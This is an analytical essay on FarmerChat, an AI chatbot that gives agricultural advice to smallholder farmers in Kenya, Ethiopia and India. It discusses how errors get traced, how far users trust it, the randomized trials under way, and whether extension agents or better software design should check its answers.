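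Rapid change also has a large benefit. Seed doesn't improve after a farmer buys it, but a developer who halves a chatbot's errors helps every user at once, including those who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Mistakes that are hard to trace

A farmer who plants a new seed sees the harvest within a season. The harvest is far from perfect evidence, and the Ugandan farmers could not detect diluted urea, but a farmer can at least plant the same seed again. People usually ask a chatbot about different things, and good advice on a maize variety is little evidence about the quality of its advice on a sick cow.

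*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents and lead farmers in Kenya often came to trust FarmerChat, Digital Green's chatbot, after trying its advice on a small scale in their own fields. One lead farmer told the researchers that its answers were "100% correct". A small trial is a sensible way to test a single recommendation, but a few such trials are a weak test of the chatbot. If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and every bad answer shows up in the field, a farmer who tries three answers still has a 51 percent chance of seeing all three work.

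Mistakes in AI advice are hard for farmers to trace, but developers can find them more easily. A seed company seldom knows who planted its seed or why, whereas FarmerChat keeps a record of each question and answer. If its developers paid to follow up a sample of cases after the harvest and asked an agronomist which answers were wrong, they could trace many of the mistakes.

### One tool for every question

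An agent's message is usually narrow, such as "plant in rows" or "wait 21 days". Researchers can test it before agents spread it, and in Malawi they also chose the districts where it made sense. Nobody can do this for every answer a chatbot might give. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that farmers ask FarmerChat about pests, fertilizer, weather, livestock health and market prices, among other things. FarmerChat's accuracy could vary widely across these subjects, so one overall figure would be of limited use to a farmer deciding whether to treat a cow.

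Some mistakes happen before the question reaches the language model. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from five AI services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including FarmerChat. In one case, software misheard a Hindi speaker's word for "mushroom", and the translation that reached the AI was about mosquitoes. Translation software has also confused some spellings of the Hindi word for rice paddy with a word for money. A farmer would probably notice an answer about mosquitoes but might miss a mix-up between two similar beetles.

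A broad tool can fit its advice to the case. A chatbot could turn soil test results into doses for many crops, as the app in Hunan did for rice. It could also check whether a field floods before recommending a method that fails on wet land, a step that programmes promoting a single method tend to skip.

That requires a chatbot that asks questions as well as answering them. For *Grounding AI in practice*, Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju held discussions with about 30 extension officers from seven countries, who described questioning farmers and adjusting to what they heard. But many AI tools offer one-way expert advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2026) found that FarmerChat also tends to do this, and Collis and colleagues write that farm chatbots still need to develop the ability to ask users for missing information.

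### Warnings that come with the answer

AI's main advantage over the technologies extension agents have carried is that users can question it without going through an agent. People tend to drop warnings when they retell advice, but a chatbot can attach the same warning to every answer. Farmers can also ask it at any time about the conditions in which a recommendation would not work.

But experiments with general disclaimers suggest that a warning that reaches everyone may still change little. The chatbot also has to detect when it is likely to be wrong. If a model guesses on 59 percent of the questions it can't answer correctly, it often gives users no warning when they most need one.

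Declining to answer is a stronger warning, because a farmer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. In 2024, FarmerChat left about a quarter of questions unanswered. Singh and colleagues report that two-thirds of these went unanswered because its documents didn't contain enough information, and that the rest were about crops it didn't cover or had nothing to do with farming.

The warnings can still get lost when users pass the advice on to their neighbours. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a survey of 450 Kenyan users, 79 percent said they had shared FarmerChat's advice in the previous 30 days, typically with about five men and four women. If they retold it as people usually retell forecasts, the neighbours heard what to do but not how far to trust it. AI therefore reduces the number of intermediaries between the source and the user, but other people still get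 the advice second-hand.

### What FarmerChat does and who uses it

Digital Green launched FarmerChat in Kenya in October 2023, and more than a million farmers now use it, according to Rural 21. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked for Digital Green, describe how it produced an answer in 2024:

1. A farmer types, speaks or sends a picture. Software turns speech into text and translates it into English if necessary.
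2. A language model works out what the farmer wants to know and splits a complicated question into simpler ones.
3. The system searches a collection of expert-checked documents and videos for relevant passages, and may add a weather forecast.
4. A language model writes an answer from this material. Software translates it back and can read it aloud.

This method, retrieval-augmented generation, gives developers more control over where the advice comes from. Collis and colleagues caution that it is "not a full safety mechanism", because the system can find the wrong passage or misstate the right one.

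The chatbot's users include extension agents, lead farmers and ordinary farmers. Agents often get questions outside their expertise, which they used to handle by searching the internet or asking a supervisor. Lead farmers, who each support 15 to 30 others in Kenya, have used the chatbot when they couldn't reach an agent. One farmer with a sick cow used it instead of paying a vet. The chatbot is therefore sometimes a reference for agents and sometimes a replacement for an agent or another expert.

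In the 2025 survey, 82 percent of users called FarmerChat's recommendations "very trustworthy", including 90 percent of women and 79 percent of men. Women were much more likely to have first heard of FarmerChat through training (42 percent, against 15 percent of men). Training may have raised their trust, but the two groups also differed in age and education. Only eight of the 450 users complained of inaccurate information. As with the Nigerian health workers who hardly ever reported an AI error, this could mean that mistakes were rare or that users didn't notice them.

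In the survey, 60 Decibels also compared what farmers said they had done with what FarmerChat had told them. The interviewers asked about farmers' recent questions without knowing the chatbot's answers. About two-thirds of users said they had acted on an answer, and 49 percent of all users reported doing something that fully or partly matched FarmerChat's advice. In one mismatch, FarmerChat recommended rearing black soldier flies and the farmer bought pesticides.

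That is better evidence of adoption than asking people whether they follow advice, but it doesn't show calibrated reliance, because nobody checked whether the advice was right. A farmer who didn't follow it might have rejected a bad answer, misunderstood a good one or been short of money.

IFPRI is working with Digital Green on user tests in India and Kenya that include a review of the accuracy of chatbot answers. Rural 21 gives only preliminary observations, including that trust rises when the advice fits farmers' own experience and what other advisers tell them. Such agreement is a reasonable sign that an answer is right, but a chatbot is most useful when it corrects a mistaken belief, which may be when farmers are least inclined to trust it.

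### The trials under way

Two large registered randomized trials will measure what FarmerChat does for farmers, one through agents and one without them. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) covers about 2,600 households in 317 villages, and *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) covers 3,000 participants in 600 Kenyan villages.

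| | Ethiopia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Control (105 villages); training for agents (106); training for agents, who are also asked to enrol farmers (106) | Control; FarmerChat; motivational video; both (150 villages each) |
| Primary outcomes | Use of FarmerChat; knowledge; confidence; adoption; productivity | Access to and use of extension; knowledge and adoption; decision-making |
| Planned end | January 2028 | March 2027 |

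Neither has published results. The Ethiopian trial can show whether farmers gain when their agent has the chatbot, and whether they gain more when the agent also puts it on their phones, but it has no group that gets the app without an agent. In Kenya, the researchers help farmers install the app and give them some advice on wording questions. The video, which features a local farmer, is meant to raise farmers' ambitions and get them thinking about new methods, not to teach them how to judge AI.

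The researchers have since added two smaller comparisons in the Kenyan villages with FarmerChat. In some of these villages, Digital Green will introduce more people to the app, and in others users will meet to share their experiences and give feedback. If someone measures it, the meetings could show whether users pool what they know about the chatbot's mistakes.

Neither trial lists the rejection of wrong advice among its primary outcomes. In Ethiopia, this could make a harmful result look like a good one. The trial's sample-size calculations use row planting as one measure of success, but for teff, row planting took more labour without clearly raising profits. The trial can reliably detect a rise of 3.4 percentage points in row planting, but it can reliably detect a rise in farm revenue only if revenue grows by about 21 percent. Researchers could therefore find that FarmerChat spreads row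 planting without learning whether farmers earn more. Showing farmers and agents a few right and wrong answers, and asking which they would follow, would directly measure whether they can tell good advice from bad, at little cost.

*Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) reports a trial comparing ways to use a digital advisory app, although not specifically an AI chatbot. The trial covered 1,760 households in 160 villages in Uttar Pradesh, India, where farmers used the app through an agent, by themselves or both ways. Compared with control villages, use of less familiar methods, such as intercropping and banks of earth to collect water, rose most, while use of methods farmers already knew well changed little. The abstract attributes the gains to combining the app with an agent, but it reports them for app users as a whole, so it offers little guidance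 on which way worked best.

### Giving farmers the tool without an agent

The shortage of agents is the strongest argument for giving farmers direct access to AI. Davis and colleagues add that some agents' advice is tied to selling products or winning votes. A chatbot is available at night and costs little per user. Phone advice without an agent has produced small but worthwhile gains in India. Direct access also avoids relying on an agent to pass on warnings or choose among the AI's answers, tasks the health workers in Kano did poorly.

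The best objection is that the farmers who most need advice may never use the tool. Fifty-one percent of the Kenyan users had attended a university, polytechnic or similar institution, and 72 percent were men. About half first heard of FarmerChat through training, a demonstration, its staff or an extension agent, so the app relied heavily on people to find its users. Many farmers may also lack a smartphone. 60 Decibels cites an industry estimate that 42 percent of Kenyan women and 50 percent of men have access to one.

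A voice service that works on any phone would partly address this objection, and Collis and colleagues found phone lines indispensable for reaching women and older farmers. But somebody still has to tell people the service exists and help them with their first question. An agent could do that in a short visit without becoming an AI teacher.

### Improving the tool instead of training its users

A second alternative is to spend the training money on improving the tool. A course reaches one class at a time and may soon be out of date, while a change to the software reaches everyone who uses it. For the ASHAs in Rajasthan, the chatbot's voice had a far larger effect on how many wrong answers they accepted than any AI course has had.

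Many FarmerChat users asked one question about a topic and stopped, partly because they found it hard to word another. In February 2024 the developers added follow-up questions that users could tap. At peak times, these accounted for more than 45 percent of all interactions. If one of the suggestions were "When would this not work?", many farmers might ask about the limits of the advice without being trained to, though nobody appears to have tested this.

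A developer who relies on users' opinions may improve the wrong things. FarmerChat's developers use ratings and comments to refine it, and people may rate a confident wrong answer highly, as the ASHAs' preferences suggest. Users also dislike a tool that admits its limits. One Kenyan farmer complained that FarmerChat wouldn't diagnose an avocado because the crop wasn't in the app, and others have asked for guaranteed responses. Meeting these requests could make the chatbot more popular but also make it guess more often. Better design can replace much of the training only if someone measures errors separately from user satisfaction.

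### Using agents to check the answers

Davis and colleagues favour a hybrid in which AI supports the relationship between agent and farmer. An agent can visit the field, notice things the farmer didn't mention and be held accountable for the advice afterwards. One Kenyan user of FarmerChat said he already confirms its recommendations with a farm-supply dealer before applying them, but a dealer may profit from the answer, whereas a public agent usually doesn't.

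Agents could check only a small share of the AI's answers. FarmerChat's 8,805 Kenyan users asked about 26 questions each in roughly the first year. If the 1,500 farmers served by one agent did the same, the agent would get about 39,000 questions a year, or 156 per working day. If the agent got only the riskiest 5 percent, such as questions about pesticide doses or animal medicines, there would be about eight a day. The software would have to select these questions by subject, because farmers may not know which answers are dangerous.

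The most serious objection is that agents may be poor at checking these answers. Many agents turn to FarmerChat because they don't know the answer themselves, and the Kano trial suggests that reviewing AI advice is hard even for people with a three-year diploma. An agent's approval could then make wrong answers more persuasive without making them less common.

The check would be more useful if agents focused on what they are likely to know better than the chatbot, such as whether the field floods, which products the local shop sells, and what happened when a neighbour tried the same method. They could also compare the recommended dose with the label. The ASHAs' results suggest that training in crops and pests may help agents with these checks as much as training in AI.
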